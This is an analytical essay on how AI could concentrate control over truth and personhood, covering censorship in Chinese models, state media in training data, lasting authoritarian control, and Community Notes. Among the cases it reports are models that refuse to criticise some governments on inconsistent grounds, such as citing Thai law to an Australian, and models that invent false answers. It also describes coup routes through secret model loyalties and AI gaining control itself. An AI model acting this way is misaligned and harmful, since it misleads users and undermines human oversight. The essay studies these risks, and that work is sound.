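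To see how these rules might affect answers, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine AI models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American ones refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Unlike a refusal, a confidently invented answer gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

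Two of Pan and Xu's results fit deliberate restriction better than differences in training texts as the reason Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. First, all the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Second, on 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused much less and the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. The evidence from false answers is weaker, because the American models also gave completely wrong answers 6% to 10% of the time, and two of the Chinese models did about as well. Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove that the regulations caused the refusals.

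Several offices share these powers:

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| **Approving AI models** | The internet regulator, under rules from seven agencies |
| **Scripting news** | The Communist Party's Publicity Department |
| **Labelling AI-made content** | Platforms and AI companies, under rules from four agencies |
| **Issuing online identities** | A national platform, under rules from six departments that include the police ministry |
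| **Approving films and video games** | Separate offices for film and publishing |

For a merger to be complete, one office's decision would also have to trigger another's. For example, the police might cancel a person's online identity because platforms kept labelling their videos as AI-made. Nobody appears to have documented such a link, and the identity service is officially voluntary.

The division gives citizens little protection, however, because all the Chinese offices answer to the same party leadership. Judged by which institution could settle a dispute among them, the party comes closer than any other known body to holding every power of classification at once. Its control is still incomplete, since some people get around the firewall and few had signed up for the identity service when its rules came out.

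### Influence over other people's models

A government can also affect AI answers without regulating the company that makes the model. Developers train models on huge collections of internet text. State news agencies publish a great deal of free text, while many newspapers charge for theirs or block the programs that collect it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this effect in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*.

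Researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, at between 3% and 24% depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

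Waight and colleagues then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the text was in their training data. Nobody outside the companies can retrain those models, so the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages and unscripted state news on the same subjects had a weaker effect in the same direction. Llama 2's original training data included little Chinese, so a model trained on far more might change less.

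Waight and colleagues report on their project website that they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know the purpose of the comparison judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. Models described the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They repeated three of the studies with newer models and got similar results.

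The researchers acknowledge that each study's result could have other explanations. For example, writers in a country with a popular government may praise it without being told to. But the researchers argue that state control of the media best explains the six results together, and they believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Now that the effect is publicly known, a government could try to produce it on purpose.

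Speakers of smaller languages may have the least protection. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text available for training. A person who asks a question in English draws on text from many countries and rival newspapers, but in a language with a few official outlets and little else, the training text may contain no rival account.

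Models may also carry one country's restrictions to users elsewhere. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, from American and Chinese companies, to write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Some gave reasons that were inconsistent with their other answers. For example, a model might refuse to criticise Xi Jinping, citing a general rule against criticising named leaders, then write a flyer against Donald Trump.

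The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested a small number of prompts and could not tell what caused the difference. Some caution may be sensible, because a protest flyer can put its author in danger in a repressive country. But one model's reply to the researchers was that it could not produce content that broke Thailand's law against insulting the king, a law that does not apply to an Australian. A company can try to correct such slants. Anthropic, for example, reported a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). The developer of such a test still has to decide which answers count as even-handed.

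### What stands in the way

Competition is the most obvious obstacle, because a user refused by one model can try another. Rivals may also improve one another. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe Leung and Strumpf's study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. It found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later attracted more readers and more human editing, and that editing rose more where the two versions differed more. Competition helps less when rivals share a weakness, as three models do if they all draw on the same scripted news.

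It is uncertain whether competition will last. In the discussion of *New 80k problem profile*, a reader raised an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, that advanced AI will greatly increase the advantages of size. Large human organisations waste effort on coordination, which copies of one AI system might avoid. Hadshar replied that a single system might be less inventive, and that all its copies could fail in the same way. She also thought that size would lead to extreme concentration only if one developer's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. Governments can also intervene. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans Google from favouring its own services in search results.

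Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it hard for one company to control the answers people get from AI. Nobody can withdraw the copies, and users can change them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks the American company Perplexity had released a retrained version that answered questions the original avoided. But a downloadable model doesn't help someone without a personhood credential, because websites would still have to accept any substitute she made herself.

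Rivalry between states makes a worldwide authority less likely. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the American government is unlikely to let a Chinese agency decide which Americans are real. But rivalry can also strengthen a government at home, because it gives officials a patriotic reason to block foreign services. Residents then lose the foreign newspapers and AI models that might have contradicted their government.

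Hadshar points out that almost everybody, including most powerful people, would lose if a few people took control, so they have reason to resist. Public distrust ended the American Disinformation Governance Board within months, but the board's alarming name made it easy to oppose. If a popular assistant gradually gained the same influence, its opponents would have no single event to organise around.

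### The case for fragmentation

Many people fear the opposite outcome, in which nobody has authority because everyone believes a different source. Forethought describes how this could happen in another article on AI and people's understanding of the world. AI makes it cheap to produce absorbing content for every taste and harder to tell which evidence is real. People retreat into bubbles where their AI systems filter everything they see, and they rarely encounter outside views. On this account, a single judge of truth is unlikely because too few people would accept its rulings.

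Current evidence partly supports the objection. Musk founded Grokipedia because he distrusted Wikipedia, and people who distrust both could use AI to write a third encyclopedia. But the split is far from complete, since Mehdizadeh and colleagues found a very similar mixture of source types in nearly half of the article pairs they compared. The subjects with the largest differences included the Holocaust, George Washington and Lenin, while articles on Switzerland and the iPod drew on almost the same mixture.

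Fragmentation and monopoly can also exist together. Each country could have a single authority and reject everyone else's, so the world would look divided while each citizen had only one source. Or one company could supply everybody's assistant and let each one flatter its user. Two neighbours would then hear opposite accounts of whether Marta's ward was open, and the company could change both. In the past, anyone seeking this kind of influence had to persuade many editors and broadcasters, but Forethought notes that influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people or organisations.

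A ruler who mainly wants to prevent organised opposition might be content with fragmentation. If residents of twenty towns each believe a different story about their hospitals, they are no more likely to march together than if an official had deleted every post. But Forethought suggests that the same unreliable information could confuse powerful people, since their AI systems would learn from it too. It is unsure whether they could keep better information for themselves.

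Confusion could also create demand for a single judge. People who can no longer settle an argument by looking something up might welcome an official assistant that promised to settle it for them. But after years of hearing that everybody else's sources were lying, many would not trust whoever ran it. The operator would then need some other way to make people use it, such as a law requiring schools, courts and benefit offices to accept its answers.

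## Could such control become permanent?

A law could force people to use an official assistant, but a later government could repeal it. Systems of control have ended or leaked before. England's Parliament let licensing lapse, foreign printers kept banned books in circulation, and East Germany's leaders lost power within weeks of the great march in Leipzig. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks fear that AI could remove whatever ended or weakened these systems. Their argument goes roughly like this:

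1. A government or company controls most of what people can find out and decides who may take part in public life.
2. Until now, such control has depended on large numbers of people who could refuse orders, on citizens whose work paid for it, and on leaders who eventually died. Freer countries also showed people what they were missing.
3. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, censors and taxpayers, and go on pursuing a leader's aims after his death.
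4. Whoever is in charge when the last of these limits disappears will stay in charge, even if nearly everyone objects.

These researchers write mostly about armies, economies and heads of state, and say little about an office that rules on what is true or who is human. Such an office would face the same limits, but it could help a regime escape some of them, for example by blocking news from freer countries or refusing credentials to people who organise protests.

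"Permanent" control could mean control that lasts a very long time or control from which humanity cannot recover. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* defines a totalitarian regime as one that forces its whole population into complete obedience to the state, and calls it stable if it lasts for centuries or millennia. In *The Precipice* (2020), which an earlier version of the same profile quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord asks instead whether people could recover afterwards. If a regime ended and left all of humanity's chances open, he would call it a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

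By Ord's test, an authority on truth could do lasting damage even if it did not stay in power very long. Arendt pointed out that nobody can recover a lost fact by reasoning. After eighty years, about as long as Communists ruled Russia, someone who saw an event at 20 would be 100. If one office had controlled every archive during that time, its successors could restore free speech and still not know what had happened.

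### Why earlier regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument about what brings such regimes down in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He had published highlights on the economics website Econlib in 2005. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. Hitler's state lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao's death.

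Caplan's answer is that succession decides how long a regime lasts. When a founder who believes in the system dies, the next leaders have often seen that people in freer countries live better. The regime could keep its future leaders from finding out, but then it would fall behind its rivals in science and weapons. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is a move towards world government. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, argues that a world regime would have no rival to overthrow it and no freer country to make its subjects restless.

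Caplan suggested that a regime might use genetic screening to keep sceptics out of its leadership. In a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagined a party that barred anyone with an inherited tendency towards critical thinking, or even bred loyal citizens. Current science is far from making this possible, because genes predict an individual's politics very poorly. 80,000 Hours raises another possibility, lie detectors based on AI or brain scans. A cheaper method might be for the authority to keep a lifelong file of its rulings on everything a candidate had posted and promote people with no rulings against them, though that would favour careful liars as well as believers.

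North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, even though a much richer and freer country that speaks the same language lies across the border. One reader commenting on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggested that a dictator usually removes every rival as ruthless as himself, so a milder person succeeds him, whereas a family can raise an equally brutal heir. Another reader doubted that families do this well. But the regime has survived by accepting poverty and isolation, which supports the half of Caplan's dilemma about falling behind.

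Caplan also drew his conclusion from a handful of regimes, and the death of a leader did not always end control of information. Succession made the Soviet and Chinese governments less murderous, but Glavlit went on censoring Soviet texts for more than thirty years after Stalin's death, and China's Communist Party still decides what newspapers print.

### Software in place of censors and soldiers

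Seizing power can take very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, according to 80,000 Hours. Keeping power takes many more, as the Stasi's payroll showed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this need by replacing soldiers and civil servants, and describe three ways this might help a small group:

- A head of state could have government and military systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law.
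- A company's leader could give its models a secret loyalty, which each generation of models would then build into the next.
- A few officials or executives could keep the best systems for weapons, planning, hacking and persuasion to themselves.

The report focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, no greater than has occurred before. But software could replace censors long before it could replace generals, because sorting posts takes far less skill than planning a coup.

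Suppose people in one country write 500 million posts a day and a censor can read 1,000. Checking every post would take 500,000 censors. If software checks them all and passes 1 in 1,000 to a person, 500 censors are enough. A government can choose 500 people for their loyalty much more easily than 500,000.

Someone has already tried to build such software. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to train a language model to flag anything sensitive to the Chinese government. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. One used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which a list of banned words would probably miss. TechCrunch could not establish who built the system, and the leak did not show how well it worked or whether anyone used it.

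YouTube showed more clearly what happens when software takes over from people. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human moderators at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without review. It took down about 11 million in three months, roughly double the usual number. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube restored around half of those videos. That software is now old, but the incentives have not changed. YouTube brought its moderators back because it was deleting too much, but a censor who fears protest more than error might accept the excess deletions.

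Software still can't arrest people or keep the servers running by itself, so an authority needs police and engineers, who can refuse. Weapons that choose their own targets would weaken this limit too. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would, by 2030, field a lethal weapon system with no human involved in its decisions.

The person giving the orders also takes a risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems have aims of their own, they may end up controlling the country. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would make the result worse if a reckless one went ahead.

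Even before AI, popular resistance may have limited dictators less than people think. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises greatly overestimated how much the threat of revolution constrains them.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

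People could lose control without anyone planning a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and books and films need human authors and audiences. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each replacement may look sensible, but the institutions will have less and less reason to respond to what people want. Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. For example, a company that earns more from AI can lobby for looser rules that let it replace more workers.

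80,000 Hours treats gradual disempowerment as closely related to its own concern, extreme power concentration. In extreme power concentration a few people still hold power, whereas in gradual disempowerment all humans may lose it to AI systems. The same trends could lead to either. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would still have elections, but it would have less to gain from healthy, educated and contented citizens.

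If a classification authority rules that the nurses complaining online are bots, Marta and her colleagues can still prove they exist by going on strike, because the hospital will notice. If machines did the nursing, the nurses would lose both their wages and this way of proving they exist.

Strikes have forced a government to loosen censorship before. In August 1980, workers in Gdańsk occupied their shipyard, and they had enough economic power to make the Polish government agree to allow independent unions and limit censorship by law. The law, passed the next year, let publishers mark where a censor had made a cut and appeal to a court. In December 1981 the government imposed martial law, and because soldiers obeyed its orders, it was able to take back much of what it had conceded.

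Oil-rich states may show how a government behaves when it needs its citizens less, but the research is divided. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that oil did not make them more authoritarian. It is also uncertain whether AI will leave most people without useful work. 80,000 Hours accepts that workers usually moved to new jobs after earlier waves of automation, but doubts that they could if AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly every task.

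*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is a short piece of speculative fiction in which beliefs become permanent without any central authority. Each political camp has its own AI adviser, and so do management consultants. The advisers come to agree on facts people can soon check, such as next month's prices, and compete for followers on questions nobody can test. After a few years hardly anyone changes adviser. The most accurate adviser is slow, expensive and unpopular, and a rival has become very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one.

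### How persuasive is AI?

A regime that could talk people into anything would not need to worry much about refusal. Past propaganda moved opinion modestly and sometimes backfired, but broadcasters could not answer a listener's objections, as a chatbot can. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

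*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how AI changes political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

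Such results suggest that a government could persuade citizens with a model trained to do so, without needing a detailed file on each of them. They also show that a model can talk people out of false beliefs, and a rival or a foreign broadcaster could use one to do that. But participants in experiments like these agree to a short conversation and can read whatever they like afterwards. Nobody has measured what happens to people who consult only one adviser for ten years, so the studies can't show the limit of a model's power to persuade.

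### A ruler misled by his own records

An authority that falsifies the record also has to rely on it when making decisions. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials who feared punishment reported enormous harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958. It later cut the figure to 200 million, but by then it had taken grain from villages based on the false reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao remained in power until he died, seventeen years after the figure was corrected, so a ruler's ignorance can be disastrous for the population without ending his rule.

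AI could help rulers learn what people think, since software can read millions of private messages that no official would dare to summarise honestly. But people who know that software is reading their messages will censor themselves there too, so the ruler will still see the false loyalty that Kuran described. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that machine learning could make this worse, because a system trained on distorted data repeats the distortions and makes them seem more authoritative. Waight and colleagues found that scripted news reaches commercial models, which makes the problem plausible, though they did not study models that advise governments.

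A government might avoid this by keeping a true record for itself. Chinese leaders have long received news reports that ordinary readers never see. But the people who write them also have careers to protect, and an official could leak an accurate internal archive.

This objection does not appear among those that 80,000 Hours answers.

### Which limits does AI weaken?

| Limit on past systems | Effect of AI on the limit | Evidence |
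|---|---|---|
| **Foreign sources** | Weakens it where the state controls the AI assistants, strengthens it where people can download foreign models | Pan and Xu's refusal rates, and the retrained copy of DeepSeek's R1 |
| **Human enforcers** | Weakens it for checking posts, with little known effect yet on the use of force | The leaked Chinese database and YouTube's experience in 2020 |
| **Rulers' own ignorance** | Leaves it roughly alone, since rulers get more data but much of it is distorted | Waight and colleagues' study of scripted news, but no direct test |
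| **Succession** | Leaves it alone so far, but could weaken it | Arguments only |
| **Economic dependence on citizens** | Leaves it mostly alone so far, but would weaken it if machines did most work | Divided research on oil states, and forecasts about jobs |

The strongest evidence that such control could last concerns the clerical work of censorship. There is no evidence on succession, which Caplan considered decisive. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police, and keep its goals fixed by making many copies of it and correcting errors in them. Nobody has kept an AI system's goals constant for even a few decades, let alone in a changing world.

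One surviving limit may be enough to bring a regime down eventually. As an invented example, if each of the five limits independently had a 10% chance per decade of ending the regime, it would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting a century (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If AI removed four of them, that chance would rise to 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 38,000. For that chance to exceed one in three, the regime would have to cut the risk from the remaining limit to 1% per decade (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Permanent control therefore requires much stronger assumptions than a century of control.

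### Objections and replies

The most familiar obstacle to permanent control is rival countries. 80,000 Hours replies that a country with a large enough lead in AI could conquer the others or frighten them into giving way. It adds elsewhere that AI might let states make unbreakable commitments, so that a regime could use threats to make its rivals recognise it for ever. Both replies assume a very large lead. 80,000 Hours concedes that if AI speeds up AI research only a little, no developer may be able to keep such a lead. It also accepts that there might be a low limit to how far people can be persuaded, and that existing laws and institutions might cope. It responds that the danger is still likely enough to worry about, but this does not refute the objections.

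New technology also helps rebels. Ord mentions the internet and encrypted messages, and thinks the balance could stay where it is or even shift towards freedom. An authority that issues personhood credentials could weaken this advantage, since encryption hides a message's contents but does not help someone who can't open an account.

Some people might welcome a single authority because it could reduce other dangers. With one AI developer there would be no race in which companies neglect safety, and with one dominant country there would be no war between great powers. Fewer people would have access to technology that could help them make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours gives three replies. Regulation, international agreements and technical work could manage those risks without a dictator. The struggle to become the single authority could make everyone more reckless. And some measures, such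 as auditing AI systems for hidden aims, help against both concentrated power and the other dangers. 80,000 Hours still says it is unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

Another objection is that a ruler with nothing to fear might be kinder. Governments restrict speech partly to protect themselves, so a regime that could never fall would have less reason to do it. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because spite and fanaticism would remain, and because nobody could hold the ruler to good intentions. A ruler would also have to watch for opposition to feel that secure, and this surveillance is much of what people object to.

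### Two published estimates

Few people have estimated how likely this is. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

80,000 Hours estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology will make lasting control possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. It stresses how uncertain each figure is. Doubling all three would raise the estimate eightfold, to 2.5%.

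Neither estimate covers an authority that rules only on truth, fiction and personhood, or one that lasts fifty years in a single country. Either would require fewer things to go wrong. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian government entrenching itself in one large country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

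## Can claims and people be classified without a single final judge?

Courts, fact-checkers, banks and websites will go on classifying claims and people, and a faction may one day control any of them. One way to compare designs is to suppose that this has already happened to the main classifier, and then ask:

1. Who outside it could notice?
2. Who could contradict it in front of the same readers?
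3. Who could reverse its decisions?

The Indian state of Jharkhand did badly on the first question when it refused to publish the names it had cut from its pension lists. Singapore's law does better on all three questions, though one party needed almost two years to get part of a ruling reversed. Community Notes, on the social network X, is the most closely studied system without a single judge of claims.

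### How the bridging rule works

Volunteers on X write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under the bridging rule, a note appears below the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. When Twitter, as X was then called, first tested the system in 2021, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging rule that replaced this vote, which a large or well-organised group could win on its own.

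Their method counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then assumes that each rating is roughly this sum:

rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*(rater) is how lenient this rater is, and *f* stands for viewpoint, which can be positive or negative. If a rater and a note have the same viewpoint, the last term raises the expected rating. Approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain goes into *i*(note), the note's helpfulness. The program estimates viewpoints from people's past ratings, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5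 and 0.5.

Suppose somebody posts that the emergency ward at Marta's hospital is open all night. One volunteer writes a note with a photo of the closing times on the door, and another writes one saying that the government has ruined the hospital. Suppose also that government supporters have a viewpoint of 1 and opponents −1, and that μ and leniency add up to 0.4 for everyone. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two groups' ratings, minus 0.4.

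| | Closing times on the door | "The government has ruined this hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents who found it helpful** | 42 of 50 (0.84) | 90 of 95 (0.95) |
| **Supporters who found it helpful** | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 0 of 5 (0) |
| **Share of all ratings** | 82% | 90% |
| **Helpfulness** | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| **Would the old 84% vote publish it?** | No | Yes |
| **Does the bridging rule publish it?** | Yes | No |

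The real program estimates everything at once from millions of ratings and treats notes with few ratings more cautiously, so its scores would differ. It also measures agreement, which doesn't guarantee truth because people who disagree about politics can still share a mistake.

### What the notes miss

Published notes seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites an outside study of notes on Covid-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Another study it cites found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared.

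But most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, about 12% were published and 85% never got enough agreement either way. Half of the notes published in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post. Notes in German do worse, according to the Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025), with 6% published and half of those taking more than 19 hours. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes work once they are attached but often come after a post has spread fastest.

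Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared notes about four elections with all the notes written in the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were published. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because a rule that requires agreement will result in the fewest published notes on the topics where people agree least. In June 2026, posts on X, one of which got 4.6 million views, falsely claimed that a late batch of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had included none for the conservative Spencer Pratt. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people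 wrote notes correcting the claim, but none reached consensus.

Raters can also block a note on purpose. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters. In their more realistic simulations, the program left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought was helpful, it published no helpful notes. Real saboteurs may be less consistent, but the Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against an accurate note. The note, already published, lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the appeal worked.

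The bridging rule therefore makes it hard for one faction to publish a false note but fairly easy to block a true one. A minister whose supporters rate notes in large numbers could keep corrections off his own posts without controlling X. The Oversight Board, advising Meta on its version of the system, wrote that notes can help during elections in countries with free media and an active civil society. It advised leaving out countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks, where an alternative to the official version of events would be most valuable.

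### Who writes the notes and who sets the rule

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI programs that write notes, which human volunteers then rate. Miller and colleagues report that one of these programs, X's own Community Writer, which runs on the company's Grok models, wrote 41% of the notes proposed between 2 and 29 June 2026 and 52% of those published. On 42% of the posts that received a published note, no human had proposed one. The number of notes published per day rose by 86% in about a year, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that rise is due to AI.

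When the program and another writer both proposed a note, the program was first 60% of the time. But it depends on users to point out suspicious posts, and half the posts on its longest list of candidates were already more than three hours old when they were added. To save the volunteers' time, it drops drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept, and it may delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. A few hostile early raters might therefore cause the program to delete a correct note before anyone else has judged it.

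X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, based on how well its earlier ones did. The writer's score is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI writer to correct them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, from her newsletter Agents of Influence, describes how this system encouraged the bot to write about health to improve its numbers. Its notes on topics like the causes of body odour did well, while those on the safety of Covid vaccines got a hostile reception.

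Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* raises the further concern that X's owner, Elon Musk, has worked to make Grok "less woke" and that Grok has made false claims about past events. Raters can reject a slanted note, but they cannot approve one that nobody has written. If Grok writes half of the notes that appear, what it overlooks matters more than what any one volunteer overlooks.

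If Musk tried to keep certain corrections off X, outsiders would have a good chance of noticing, because X publishes the scoring code, the notes and the ratings, though the results appear after a delay of about two days. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes running the first stage of the official code on the entire public record as of 5 May 2026, which took less than a day. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the scores themselves, and their estimates closely matched X's published decisions. Truong and colleagues could not test the versions that Meta and TikTok use because neither company shares its data or code with outsiders.

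Critics could contradict X by publishing the notes it had suppressed, mostly on other sites, but they could not reverse the decision. In February 2025, after notes had disputed claims about the unpopularity of Ukraine's president, Musk wrote that governments and the media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. Outsiders can compare the code before and after any such change, but they cannot undo it. They also cannot tell from the public data whether each rater is a separate person. The bridging rule works only if most of the raters are separate people acting independently, and X decides which accounts may rate.

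### Tools for tracing claims

A reader who did not trust X could use a tool that works on any site. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five such tools that AI could make possible. One extends Community Notes to the whole internet, and another highlights misleading rhetoric. The two that bear most directly on who gets to judge are provenance tracing, which applies the idea of a record of origin to claims, and reliability tracking. To trace a claim, a tool would:

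1. break an article into separate claims;
2. follow each claim's citations back to the original data or witness;
3. score each link in the chain, looking for problems such as sources that cite one another in a circle;
4. keep the results in a public database where people can endorse or dispute each link.

A reader who saw the claim "the ward is open all night" could trace it to the press office's old timetable, and might notice that three fact-checkers had all relied on it. She would not have learned this from a verdict of "true" alone. She could benefit from seeing the chain of sources even if she didn't accept the tool's score.

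Reliability tracking would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check how each turned out. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on disputed subjects, and marking those subjects as disputed. This would keep one company from choosing everybody's sources, though two users could then get opposite ratings of the same politician. Forethought estimates that assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. It says early prototypes exist but gives no results from them, so there is little evidence yet on whether people would use or trust such tools.

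Another of the five designs tests AI systems. In a "flip test", someone asks a model the same question twice and changes only the name of the organisation involved. If the model approves of a merger when its own developer is the buyer but objects when a rival is, anyone who runs the test can see the bias. Forethought suggests that organisations with good motives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. It also wants tools to leave a record that people can inspect when they disagree about which tool to trust.

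Open methods help people notice and contradict a captured tool, but trust lock-in could still make it hard to replace.

### Four promises for AI systems

Allison Stanger, a political scientist, starts from the company that runs the AI. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a few firms train the models, own the computers and change the rules of access as they please. She proposes that AI systems should make four promises:

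- **Tiering.** Users would have to prove who and where they are only for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. Everything less dangerous would stay open to everyone.
- **Privacy.** A company could show outsiders which software its computers run, but could not see what people use it for. Stanger says Apple's Private Cloud Compute already offers this kind of proof.
- **Federation.** Local bodies, connected by open standards, would run the system instead of one company.
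- **Portability.** Users could take their history with an AI system to a rival provider, as they can take a phone number to a new network.

She considers portability the most important, because users who cannot leave have no way to enforce the others.

Tiering is much narrower than a rule that every account must prove it is human. Under it, Marta could ask an assistant about her hospital, or publish what she found, without showing a passport. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and an official could gradually add to the list. Such additions might be hard to notice. Stanger's own example is an executive order of June 2026, under which the US National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models a voluntary scheme of early government access covers.

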